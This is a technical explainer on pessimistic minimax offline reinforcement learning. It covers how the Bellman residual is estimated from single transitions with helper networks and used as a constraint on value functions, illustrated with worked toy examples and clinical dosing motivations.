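# Bellman-residual constraints in minimax offline reinforcement learning with neural networks

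## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset, and what the Bellman residual measures

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate reward and also affects the situation in which the next one is made. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers say "batch"), the algorithm must learn a decision rule only from a dataset of past decisions and their results. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for this approach. In clinical trials, recommendation or online teaching, people are part of the environment, nobody has a good simulator of them, and an untrained algorithm that experimented on them could do harm.

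One family of offline methods sets the problem up as a game. For each candidate decision rule, the method finds the lowest estimate of the rule's long-run value that still fits the data, and it then picks the rule whose lowest estimate is highest. Here, an estimate fits the data if a quantity called the Bellman residual is small on average over the dataset.

### States, actions and values

For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, divided the records of adult sepsis patients in the MIMIC-IV hospital database into 24-hour steps and studied how to dose glucocorticoids at each step. The state s is the recorded information about the patient at the start of a step, the action a is the dose, the reward r is a number that scores the outcome, such as survival, and s′ is the patient's state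 one step later. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) instead uses 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as its actions. The formal model is a Markov decision process, in which the distribution of r and s′ depends on s and a but not on anything earlier. This is a strong assumption for patients because s must contain everything relevant about their past.

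A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its return is

J(π) = E_π[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expected sum for a trajectory that starts in s with action a and follows π from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times the largest single reward when γ = 0.99.

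The dataset holds n tuples (s, a, r, s′), one for each recorded step. The pairs (s, a) follow a distribution μ, which reflects which patients came in and what their clinicians tended to do (the behaviour policy). Most of the theory treats the tuples as independent draws, but successive days of one patient are not independent. In *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove their results for data in which the future depends weakly on the past.

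One way to estimate how good another policy π would have been is to reweight whole trajectories, so that a recorded stay counts for more if π was more likely than the clinicians to take those actions. This estimate is unbiased, but the weights multiply along the trajectory. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability at every step. If π always takes the first action, a recorded trajectory of 20 steps matches π about once in a million times. Nearly all the data are then wasted, even though half of the individual steps show the action that π takes. Value functions avoid this waste because they work with single steps.

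They do so through the Bellman operator T^π, which turns any function f of states and actions into another one:

(T^π f)(s, a) = E[ r + γ f(s′, π) | s, a ].

Here f(s′, π) is the average of f(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π takes in s′. The true value function Q^π is the only solution of f = T^π f, because applying T^π to any two functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. The Bellman residual of f is f − T^π f. If f assigns a value of 80 to a dose in a patient's current state, and the expected reward plus f's discounted value one day later is 70, the residual at that state and dose is 10. The residual is useful because one can define and check it without knowing Q^π, which is unknown.

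### Why greedy choices overestimate

If we fit a value function to the data and then take the action with the highest fitted value in each state, we can end up choosing a worse action because it was rarely tried. This can happen even in a problem with a single state, a setting Jiang and Xie also use. Suppose 1,000 patients received dose A and 70% recovered, while only four received dose B, whose true recovery rate is 50%. With probability 5/16, at least three of the four recover, and B looks better than A. With four more rarely used doses just like B, the chance that at least one of the five looks better than A rises to about 85%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but taking the maximum favors estimates that happened to err upward, and rarely tried actions have the largest errors.

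The overestimation gets worse over several steps. In Q-learning, the standard way of learning the values of the best policy, the regression target is r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′), so every target includes the maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an overestimate at s′ passes back to the states that lead there, and that the dataset contains no trial of the action that could correct it. An online learner would try the action, get a lower return than it predicted, and lower its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) treated this extrapolation error as the central obstacle for off-policy methods on fixed data, and proposed keeping the policy close to the recorded states and actions.

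Neural networks add another bias. A network of ReLU units, which output max{0, x}, tends to become linear away from its training data, so a fitted value that rises towards the edge of the recorded actions keeps rising beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this effect on four datasets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline control, by training a value network on the recorded actions only and then searching for the actions that maximised its output. In the data for a simulated hopping robot, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, and the maximising actions averaged 0.95. On the other three datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the maximising actions 0.98 or 0.99. The maximising actions were therefore almost at the controls' limit and well outside the usual range of the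 data.

In medicine such a mistake could hurt someone, and it is hard to catch. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which studies children who need heart-lung support, points out that nobody can test the learned policy on patients first, so its value must also be estimated from logged data. The data leave the value of a rare action uncertain, but rarity alone does not make an action unsafe, as *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) cautions. One way to deal with this uncertainty is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data do not rule out. Turning this into a method requires knowing how wrong a function with a small Bellman residual can be about a policy's return.

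### From the residual to the return

Let f be any bounded function, and let J_f(π) be the return that f predicts for π, which is the average of f(s_0, π) over initial states. Let d^π be the occupancy of π, the discounted share of time that π spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Now average the residual of f over this distribution. Writing out T^π gives

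E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( f(s_t, a_t) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ) ].

Every value of f after the first appears twice in the sum, with a minus sign at one step and with a plus sign and the same discount at the next. These pairs cancel. What remains inside the expectation is f(s_0, a_0) minus the discounted sum of rewards, and the expectations of those two are J_f(π) and J(π). Dividing by 1 − γ yields the telescoping identity:

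J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] / (1 − γ).

This equality holds for every f, however poor. Because the average does not square the residuals or take their absolute values, positive residuals in some places can offset negative ones elsewhere, so f may predict the return of π correctly while being wrong almost everywhere. The average is awkward to estimate from the dataset because it runs over the pairs that π visits, while the dataset comes from μ.

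Getting from d^π to μ costs three inequalities:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ E_{d^π}[ |f − T^π f| ] / (1 − γ)

≤ √( E_{d^π}[ (f − T^π f)² ] ) / (1 − γ)

≤ √C / (1 − γ) · √( E_μ[ (f − T^π f)² ] ).

In the first inequality, positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The second holds because a mean absolute value never exceeds the root mean square. The third uses the concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. Since d^π never exceeds Cμ, replacing the weights d^π with Cμ cannot lower the average of a square. C is at least 1 because both distributions sum to one. The last average, E_μ[(f − T^π f)²], is the squared residual that the methods constrain.

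Some numbers give a feeling for the bound. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that returns run from 0 to 100. If the squared residual is 0.0001 and C is 4, the predicted return is off by at most 2. If C is 400, the bound is 20. In the coin-tossing problem C equals 2 for any length of trajectory, where the trajectory weights doubled with every step. But if π ever takes an action in a state where μ gives that action no weight, C is infinite and the bound is empty. (Finer coefficients, which look only at residuals that the function class can produce, sometimes stay finite even then.)

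Like much of the earlier theory, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) assumes that one finite C holds for all policies. This is a strong assumption for data such as hospital records, and in some problems no dataset can keep C small. For example, in a decision tree with H levels and two actions at each node, every path belongs to a different policy, so some policy has a C of at least 2^H whatever the data distribution. This is why researchers are interested in pessimistic methods, whose guarantees need a moderate C only for the comparator policy, which the learned policy has to match.

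### What the function class must contain

In practice, f comes from a class F of candidates, such as linear functions of a few features or networks of a given size. Realizability is the assumption that F contains the target, here Q^π for every policy under consideration. This is enough for ordinary regression, but reinforcement learning usually also needs completeness, the assumption that T^π f is in F for every f in F.

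The need is easiest to see in fitted Q-evaluation, the classical way to estimate Q^π. It starts from any f_0 in F. In round k, it computes the target r + γ f_{k−1}(s′, π) for every tuple and sets f_k to the function in F that predicts these targets from (s, a) with the least squared error. The correct solution to this regression is T^π f_{k−1}, not Q^π, so if F contains Q^π but not these intermediate functions, every round before the last may be wrong.

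Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, showed how badly this can end, with an example that has two states and no choices. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all costs are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The class F consists of the functions with value w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, for any number w. It is realizable, with w = 0. Applying T^π to such a function gives 2γw in both states, which is outside the class unless w is zero. With equal weight on the two states, the next round minimises (w − 2γw_k)² + (2w − 2γw_k)², and the solution is

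w_{k+1} = (6/5) γ w_k.

When γ exceeds 5/6, the estimates grow without limit from every starting point except zero. At γ = 0.99, forty rounds multiply the error almost a thousandfold. This happens even with infinite data, exact minimisation, and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function, so neither noise nor the richness of the class explains it.

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how each state affects convergence in this example. Refitting on state 2 alone gives w_{k+1} = γ w_k, which converges, while refitting on state 1 alone gives w_{k+1} = 2γ w_k, which diverges once γ exceeds 1/2. With both states in the data, the outcome depends on their proportions, which an offline learner cannot choose. At γ = 0.99, the paper's condition for convergence holds only if state 1 has less than 4% of the weight.

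Now minimise the squared residual on the same two states instead. The residual is (1 − 2γ)w in state 1 and 2(1 − γ)w in state 2, so with equal weights the squared residual is

½ w² [ (1 − 2γ)² + 4(1 − γ)² ].

For every γ below 1, the residual objective has its only minimum at w = 0, the correct answer. Because the objective is fixed, there is no sequence of regressions that could diverge. Chen and Jiang prove a related result for fitted Q-iteration, the version that seeks the optimal policy. Any fixed point the iteration reaches also solves their residual problem. If the minimum of their estimated residual is above zero, the iteration has no fixed point and oscillates, but the residual problem still has a solution.

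The residual is easier to estimate in the two-state example because the transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, each tuple shows only one of the possible next states, and squaring the sampled difference adds noise whose size depends on f. The usual way to subtract that noise is to fit a helper function g to the same one-step targets. This works only if the function class used for g contains T^π f. When g also comes from F, this requirement is again the completeness condition.

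Completeness therefore remains an assumption. Enlarging F can only help realizability, but Chen and Jiang point out that it can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, the class that holds only the zero function is complete, the one-parameter class containing it is not, and the class of all functions on the two states is complete again. A bigger model, the usual remedy for a poor fit in ordinary regression, may therefore violate completeness more than the smaller one did.

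Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a finite C are not enough, whatever the algorithm, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed problems with two actions, a C of at most 16 for all policies, and a class of two functions that contains Q^π for every policy. Any algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy in all these problems needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. That is far too many samples when the states are, say, all possible combinations of laboratory values. Learning therefore requires some stronger condition on the class or the data, and completeness is the most common choice.

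### Networks, and the whole problem

With neural networks, F is the set of functions that a ReLU network of a given width and depth can represent. With only a few actions, the policy can be computed directly from the fitted values, for example by giving higher-valued actions higher probability. For continuous actions, such as a dose in milligrams, Wu and colleagues use a separate ReLU network to approximate the probability density of the policy's actions. Neither network can be expected to represent its target exactly, so both assumptions have to hold approximately. Wu and colleagues assume that T^π f belongs to a class of smooth functions whenever f is a network, and they count the distance between smooth functions and networks as part of the error.

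The full problem, in the form that Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave it, is

max over π in Π of min { J_f(π) : f in F, Ê(f, π) ≤ ε },

where Π is the class of policies, Ê(f, π) is an estimate of the squared residual from the data, and ε is the threshold. The functions that pass the test form what is known as the version space of π. If Q^π is among them, the minimum is at most J(π), so no policy receives a score above its true return. An action that looks good only because a few records happened to turn out well then gains little, provided that some function with an acceptable residual gives it a low value. Wu and colleagues replace J_f(π) by the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the data, the predicted advantage of π over the recorded actions. This variant is relative pessimism.

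Each of the two optimisations would be hard on its own with neural networks, and the constraint contains a third. Computing Ê(f, π) means finding the best helper function for that f and π, so checking whether f is allowed requires solving a regression.

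## Estimating the squared residual from single transitions

To check whether a candidate f satisfies the constraint, one has to estimate its squared residual, E_μ[(f − T^π f)²]. The dataset does not contain T^π f. Each tuple gives only the one-step target

y = r + γ f(s′, π).

Given (s, a), y averages to (T^π f)(s, a), so a single target is an unbiased but noisy estimate of (T^π f)(s, a). The noise cancels when we average f − y over many tuples to estimate the mean of f − T^π f, but it does not cancel if we square f − y before averaging.

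### Noise that depends on the candidate

The naive estimate puts y in place of T^π f and averages (f(s, a) − y)² over the dataset. With unlimited data it converges to

E[(f − y)²] = E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] + E_μ[Var(y | s, a)].

The second term is the variance of the target around its mean. In ordinary regression, the labels don't depend on the candidate function, so their noise adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, as Jiang and Xie point out, f is part of the target, so each candidate has its own noise term. If the reward is a fixed function of state and action, this term is γ² times the average variance of f(s′, π), which is small for any f that gives similar values to all possible next states. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*,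 compare it to a penalty that favours smooth functions. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose and can weaken them as data accumulate, but this one does not shrink with more data.

A process with three states shows how much harm this can do. State s gives no reward and moves to u or v with probability 1/2 each. The process ends after u, which gives a reward of 10, or v, which gives 0. There is only one action, so f is three numbers. Let γ = 0.9, and let the data weights of s, u and v be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The true values are 10 for u, 0 for v and 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 for s. If f equals these values, the target at s is either 9 or 0, and both are 4.5 away from f(s). The naive loss is therefore 0.8 · 4.5² = 16.2, even though every residual is zero.

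Now consider a guess f that assigns the value 5 to both u and v. Its target at s is always 4.5, which equals f(s). The guess is 5 too low at u and 5 too high at v, so its naive loss is 0.1 · 25 + 0.1 · 25 = 5, much lower than the true value function's.

| Values of s, u, v | Naive loss | Variance term | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 10, 0 (true) | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0 |
| 4.5, 5, 5 (flat) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
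| 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The naive loss is smallest, among all functions on the three states, at roughly (4.5, 6.2, 3.8). Even with unlimited data, a learner that minimised it would conclude that u is better than v by 2.4 rather than 10. The naive loss is even less useful as a constraint. A threshold that admits the true values must be at least 16.2, and it then also admits the function that is zero everywhere. The pessimistic value of s is therefore at most zero, and we learn nothing from it because we already knew that s is worth at least zero, since no reward is negative.

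Jiang and Xie recount that Baird identified this problem in 1995 and proposed drawing two next states independently from the same (s, a). If y₁ and y₂ are the two targets, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) has expectation exactly (f − T^π f)², because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. In the example, with the true values, the two draws from s agree half the time, which gives 20.25, and disagree half the time, which gives −20.25. The average is 0, which is the true squared residual.

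Drawing a second next state works well in a simulator. Harmon, Baird and Klopf describe a version for gradients that uses one next state to evaluate the value function and the other to evaluate its derivative, and they note that this requires a way to generate the second state. Their test problem was a deterministic game, where the noise term is zero and one next state is enough. But hospital records contain only one next day for a patient on a given day, and nobody can rerun that day to get another. Antos and colleagues also considered borrowing the next state from a similar record, but decided against it because they would first have to define which records count as similar.

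### Subtracting the noise with a helper function

Antos and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Take any function g of states and actions, and measure how well it predicts the targets y that f produced. The same decomposition gives

E[(g − y)²] = E_μ[(g − T^π f)²] + E_μ[Var(y | s, a)].

Since the targets are the same, the variance term is the same as in the loss of f. Subtracting one loss from the other removes it, whatever g is:

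E[(f − y)²] − E[(g − y)²] = E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] − E_μ[(g − T^π f)²].

Single transitions are enough to estimate the left side. The right side is the squared residual minus the misfit of g. To make the misfit small, choose the g that predicts the targets best, which is an ordinary least-squares regression of y on (s, a). This g is the helper function, and the estimate is

Ê(f, π) = L̂(f) − min { L̂(g) : g in G },

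where L̂ is the average squared distance to the targets of f over the dataset, and G is the class of allowed helpers. Xie and colleagues use this estimator in their constraint, with F itself as G.

In the example, the helper can be any function on the three states. For the true values, the best helper is (4.5, 10, 0). Its loss is 16.2, the same as the loss of the true values, so the estimate is 0. For the flat guess, the best helper is also (4.5, 10, 0), but its loss is 0 because the target at s never varies, so the estimate is 5 − 0 = 5. Both estimates equal the correct squared residuals, and the true values now have the lower estimate.

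The price is a harder optimisation problem. Subtracting a minimum is the same as adding a maximum, so minimising Ê over f means solving

min over f in F of max over g in G of [ L̂(f) − L̂(g) ].

If F is linear and G = F, this has a closed-form solution. Antos and colleagues prove that it is the same as the solution of least-squares temporal difference learning, an older method for linear value functions. Neural networks have no such closed-form solution, and training two of them against each other introduces further difficulties.

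### The dual form

Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, arrive at a minimax problem by another route. For any number x,

x² = max over h of (2hx − h²),

and the maximum is at h = x. This is the Fenchel dual form of the square. Let δ = f(s, a) − y be the one-step error, whose average given (s, a) is the residual. Now apply the identity at every pair, with a separate value of h for each:

E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] = max over h of E[ 2 h(s, a) δ − h(s, a)² ].

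The one-step error now enters without a square, so its noise averages out and one next state per tuple is enough. (Some papers maximise hδ − h²/2 instead. This gives half the squared residual, which matters when comparing thresholds.)

The function h must depend only on s and a, not on the next state. With the true values, δ at s is 4.5 or −4.5 with equal probability. Since h(s) must be the same in both cases, the best choice is 0 and the maximum is 0. If h could also depend on the next state, it could equal δ every time, and the maximum would be the naive loss of 16.2. For the flat guess, δ is 0 at s, −5 at u and 5 at v. The best h equals δ at all three states, and the maximum is 5.

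This method agrees with the first because substituting h = f − g, as Dai and colleagues do, turns 2hδ − h² into (f − y)² − (g − y)² for every tuple. As the second network, g must represent T^π f, while h must represent the residual, which is close to zero everywhere if f is good. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) uses a third form, in which the helper predicts only the value of the next state. The reward in that setting is a fixed function of state and action, so it adds no noise.

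The SBEED algorithm applies the dual form to a slightly different equation, because it looks for the best policy rather than the value of a given one. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, of size λ, which smooths the maximum over actions. The best policy π and its state values V then satisfy

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − λ log π(a | s)

for every state and action. Each iteration first fits the helper by least squares and then takes a gradient step on V and π while holding the helper fixed. There is no need to differentiate through the helper, because at the minimum of its loss a small change in the helper has no first-order effect.

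Dai and colleagues also allow a partial correction by multiplying the helper's loss by a number η between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. In the three-state example, the true values then score 16.2(1 − η) and the flat guess scores 5 for any η, so the true values score lower only if η is above about 0.69. Setting η = 1 removes all the noise, but an intermediate value performed best when Dai and colleagues varied η on a simulated swimming robot with random transitions. They had expected this, because a helper network that cannot represent its target adds its own bias.

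### Helpers that are too small or too flexible

If G does not contain T^π f, then even with unlimited data the estimate converges to

E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] − min { E_μ[(g − T^π f)²] : g in G },

which is too low by exactly the misfit of the best helper. Suppose that every helper in G gives u and v the same value, perhaps because the network is too small to tell them apart. The flat guess needs the helper (4.5, 10, 0), but the best one available is (4.5, 5, 5), with a misfit of 5. The estimate for the flat guess is 5 − 5 = 0, so it passes any threshold.

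Using F itself as the helper class does not prevent this. In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, where the candidates have values w and 2w and only w = 0 is correct, the regression that made fitted Q-evaluation diverge also picks the helper. With equal weights, the best helper for the candidate w is the candidate (6/5)γw. The estimate works out to

(5/2) (1 − 6γ/5)² w².

At γ = 5/6 this is zero for every w, so every candidate passes, no matter how large its values are. The naive loss would have been correct here because the transitions in this example are deterministic. The whole error therefore comes from the subtraction.

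A finite dataset also causes an error in the other direction. The regression fits g to the same tuples that the estimate uses, so g fits some of their noise as well as T^π f. Its loss then falls below the true noise level, and the estimate subtracts too little. In the three-state example, suppose g can take any value at each state. Its value at s is then the average of the observed targets rather than exactly 4.5, and the estimate for the true values is on average about 20.25/n instead of 0. With 100 tuples that is only 0.2. In hospital data, however, hardly any two recorded states are identical. If each record of s also contained an irrelevant number that was different every time, such as a laboratory value with many decimals, a network large enough to memorise the records could match every target. Its loss would be zero, and the estimate for the true values would be back at about 16.2.

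For a pessimistic method, overestimating the squared residual is arguably more dangerous than underestimating it. Underestimates let extra functions satisfy the constraint, which lowers the policy's score, the minimum value among those functions. The score may then be too low to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound as long as Q^π satisfies the constraint. If overestimates cause the constraint to reject Q^π, the score may exceed the policy's true return. A larger helper network reduces underestimation but tends to increase overestimation.

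Antos and colleagues prove that, for functions f and g chosen before looking at the data, their estimate is unbiased for the squared residual minus the misfit of g. It is unbiased for the squared residual itself only with the ideal helper, g = T^π f. One could fit the helper on half of the data and compute both losses on the other half. For a fixed f, this would remove the upward error, but it would leave fewer data for each step, and the misfit would include whatever noise the helper had fitted in the first half.

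### How the estimate improves with more data

For a finite class F, the theory gives a simple rate. Assume that F contains Q^π and is complete, and use F as the helper class. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the failure probability, the function with the smallest estimate has a squared residual of at most a constant times

V_max² log(|F|/δ) / n,

where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value and |F| is the number of functions in the class.

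The error of an average usually shrinks like 1/√n, so a rate of 1/n may look surprising. It is possible because the estimate is a difference between two losses with the same targets:

(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y).

When f and g are close, the first factor is small, and most of the noise cancels. Xie and colleagues prove a bound with a 1/n term and a 1/√n term, which shrinks more slowly but is proportional to the distance between f and g. Jiang and Xie give the 1/n rate for the error of the estimate at every f in F, which seems too fast for functions with large residuals. This matters little for a tight constraint, because the hard cases are functions with residuals close to zero.

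Even the fast rate can require a lot of data. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. For a million functions and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 168,000/n. Reducing it to 0.0001, the squared residual that corresponded to a return error of at most 2 when C was 4, would take about 1.7 billion tuples, before counting the constant. Worst-case bounds like this are often far too cautious, so the number should not be taken literally. Most of the requirement comes from V_max² and the target accuracy. The size of the class matters less, since going from a million functions to a million million less than doubles the number of tuples needed.

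Networks form an infinite class, so the theory must replace |F| with a measure of how many essentially different functions they can represent. Most of the results also assume an exact solution to the minimax problem. For SBEED, Dai and colleagues prove a slower rate of 1/√n for the sampling error, using data from a single trajectory, and *Sharp Analysis of Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding* (2020) improves on their guarantees for a fixed dataset. Kang and Jang analyse the result of training with small gradient descent steps on the value network and ascent steps on the helper. For independent tuples and a smoothed version of the residual, they show that the excess error after T steps is of order 1/n + 1/T. Their proof needs conditions on the shape of the loss that one would have to verify for the networks in question. One condition is that, for a fixed value network, the helper's gradient vanishes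 only where its fit is as good as possible. If the helper class cannot represent its target, the misfit adds an error that does not shrink as n or T grows.

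## The residual as a constraint on value functions

One could estimate the squared residual, pick the function with the smallest estimate for each policy, treat it as Q^π, and choose the policy with the highest predicted return. Jiang and Xie show that the guarantee for this approach depends on the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy in Π. Even one badly covered policy can lead to a poor choice if its predicted return is too high. The max-min algorithm of Xie and colleagues instead scores each policy by the lowest return that any function in that policy's version space predicts.

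### One version space for each policy

For each policy π in Π, let F_{π,ε} be its version space, the set of functions f in F with Ê(f, π) ≤ ε, where F also serves as the helper class. The score of π is

L(π) = min { J_f(π) : f in F_{π,ε} },

and the algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on offline learning from preferences, still uses this procedure as its backbone algorithm.

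The version space differs between policies because the targets r + γ f(s′, π) depend on the actions π would take at s′. The same function can fit the data well as an estimate of a cautious dosing policy's value but badly as an estimate of an aggressive one's.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a simpler method can fail even if the function class is complete and contains Q⋆, the value function of the best possible policy, and the data cover that policy well. The method forms a single set of candidates for Q⋆ and looks for a policy that does well whichever candidate is right. In their construction, the first action leads to one of two large groups of states, A or B. From group B, the process reaches a final state where the action in the data earns the full reward. From group A, it reaches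 a final state where one of two other actions earns the full reward, but the data contain neither. The best policy earns the full reward from both groups, so Q⋆ does not distinguish them, and a class of four functions satisfies all the assumptions.

However, the learner has to find out which first action leads to group B. It can do this by detecting the small difference Δ between the immediate rewards of the two first actions, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Otherwise it must see the same intermediate state both as the result of a first action and as the start of a later step, which takes about √|S| samples, where |S| is the number of states. The difficulty disappears if F must contain Q^π for every policy. A policy that always takes the recorded final action earns less from group A than from group B, so some function in F separates the groups. This is a stronger assumption on F,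 which must now fit the values of bad policies as well as good ones.

### Why the lowest value is a safe score

If Q^π passes the test for every π in Π, no score exceeds the true return:

L(π) ≤ J_{Q^π}(π) = J(π).

This holds for all policies at once, including π̂, which the algorithm chose after looking at the data. Now take any comparator policy π in Π. Since π̂ has the highest score,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π),

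and therefore

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

The right side is the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the comparator policy's value, so it does not depend on how uncertain the values of other policies are.

The telescoping identity bounds this amount. Let f be the function that attains L(π). Its estimated residual is at most ε. If ε is about as large as the estimation error, the true squared residual is at most 2ε, and the inequalities that led from the residual to the return give

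J(π) − L(π) ≤ √(2Cε) / (1 − γ),

where C is the concentrability coefficient of the comparator alone.

Jiang and Xie point out that this argument requires F to be complete only for the comparator. For the scores to be lower bounds, F has to contain Q^π for every π in Π, but it need not be complete. Since T^π leaves Q^π unchanged, Q^π is the ideal helper for itself, so its estimated residual is zero up to sampling noise. Completeness matters for the comparator because a helper class that is too small lets extra functions into the comparator's version space, which would lower L(π) and weaken the guarantee. Extra functions do no harm for other policies, because they only lower the scores of policies that the learner does not have to match.

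One could also get a lower bound by subtracting an error bar proportional to √C from the best estimate of the return. The guarantee would be the same, but the algorithm would need C for each policy. C depends on the occupancy d^π, which depends on how the environment responds to a policy that nobody has tried. With the version space, there is no need to compute C or d^π. If π often visits pairs that are rare in the data, some function with a small estimated residual can assign them low values, which lowers the score.

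### Two small examples

In a bandit problem there is one state, the learner chooses an action (an "arm") once, and γ = 0. The residual of f at arm a is then f(a) minus the arm's true mean reward. Let F contain all functions on the arms. The best helper is the sample mean R̂(a) of each arm, and the estimate from the dataset works out to exactly

Ê(f) = Σ_a μ(a) (f(a) − R̂(a))²,

where μ(a) here stands for the arm's share of the data. To find the lowest value for the policy that always chooses a, set f equal to the sample mean on every other arm and use the whole threshold on a:

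L(a) = R̂(a) − √(ε/μ(a)).

With ε = 0.01, the lowest value the constraint allows is about 0.90 for an arm with a sample mean of 1.0 and 99% of the data, and 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 for an arm with a sample mean of 1.2 and 1% of the data. A learner that maximizes this lowest value chooses the first arm, even though the second has the higher sample mean.

The formula is a familiar confidence bound in another form. With n records, arm a has N(a) = nμ(a) of them. Setting ε = c/n for a constant c turns the deduction into √(c/N(a)), which shrinks as the arm's record count grows. With n = 1,000, the rare arm's mean of 1.2 rests on ten records. If its true mean is also 1.2, the cautious choice loses 0.2. That is within the guarantee, which limits the loss to 1.0 relative to the rare arm and 0.10 relative to the common arm.

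The next example concerns the length of the problem rather than coverage. Add a constant c to Q^π at every state and action. Applying T^π to the result gives Q^π + γc, so the residual is

(Q^π + c) − (Q^π + γc) = (1 − γ)c

everywhere. At γ = 0.99, a value function that is wrong by 10 at every pair has a residual of only 0.1 and a squared residual of 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 therefore admits it. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 10 is a tenth of the whole range of returns. This happens even if the data cover every pair perfectly, and a network can produce such a shift by changing a single bias in its output layer.

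The error matches the general bound √(Cε)/(1 − γ) with C = 1, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) cannot be removed from the bound on the value error. Reducing the possible shift from 10 to 1 requires a threshold a hundred times smaller. A constant shift c matters less for choosing a policy than for estimating its value, since the ranking of policies stays the same if all their scores fall by 10. Relative pessimism removes the shift, because c cancels in f(s, π) − f(s, a).

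### The guarantee for a finite class

In their main theorem, Xie and colleagues set the threshold to

ε = 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ) / n + 39 ε_F.

The first term accounts for sampling noise. It contains |Π| as well as |F| because, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q^π must satisfy the constraint simultaneously for every policy π in Π.

The second term covers the realizability misfit ε_F. For every policy π, some function in F has a squared residual of at most ε_F under the occupancy of every policy in Π. If F contains every Q^π, ε_F is zero. Measuring the misfit only on the data distribution would not be enough, because a function can fit the recorded pairs and still be badly wrong about the pairs that π visits.

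If ε_F is positive, a score may exceed the policy's true return by at most √ε_F/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε_F = 0.0001, this bound is 1. The threshold's allowance for misfit has a larger effect, since it equals 0.0039 and by itself permits a constant shift of about 6. Using the formula also requires knowing ε_F beforehand, which nobody does for a neural network. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that model selection might help in practice.

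The theorem bounds the regret J(π) − J(π̂) for any comparator π in Π by the sum of an on-support error and an off-support error. For any constant C₂ ≥ 1, the on-support error is of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C₂ log(|F||Π|/δ) / n) + √(C₂ (ε_F + ε_{F,F})) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_{F,F} is the completeness misfit, the largest squared distance, under the data distribution, between T^π f and the nearest function in F. This part of the bound follows from substituting the threshold into the earlier argument. The contribution of sampling noise falls like 1/√n, but more data does not reduce the misfits.

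The off-support error deals with the places where the comparator goes and the data do not. The analysis picks a distribution ν that is as close as possible to d^π but that the data still cover. "Cover" has a precise meaning here. The residual-transfer coefficient from μ to ν is the largest factor by which the squared residual of any function in F can grow when one averages over ν instead of μ, and it must be at most C₂. The off-support error is then

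1/(1 − γ) · min over ν of Σ_{s,a} max{ d^π(s, a) − ν(s, a), 0 } · D(s, a).

D(s, a) measures disagreement within the version space of π. It is the residual of the function that predicts the highest return minus the residual of the function that predicts the lowest.

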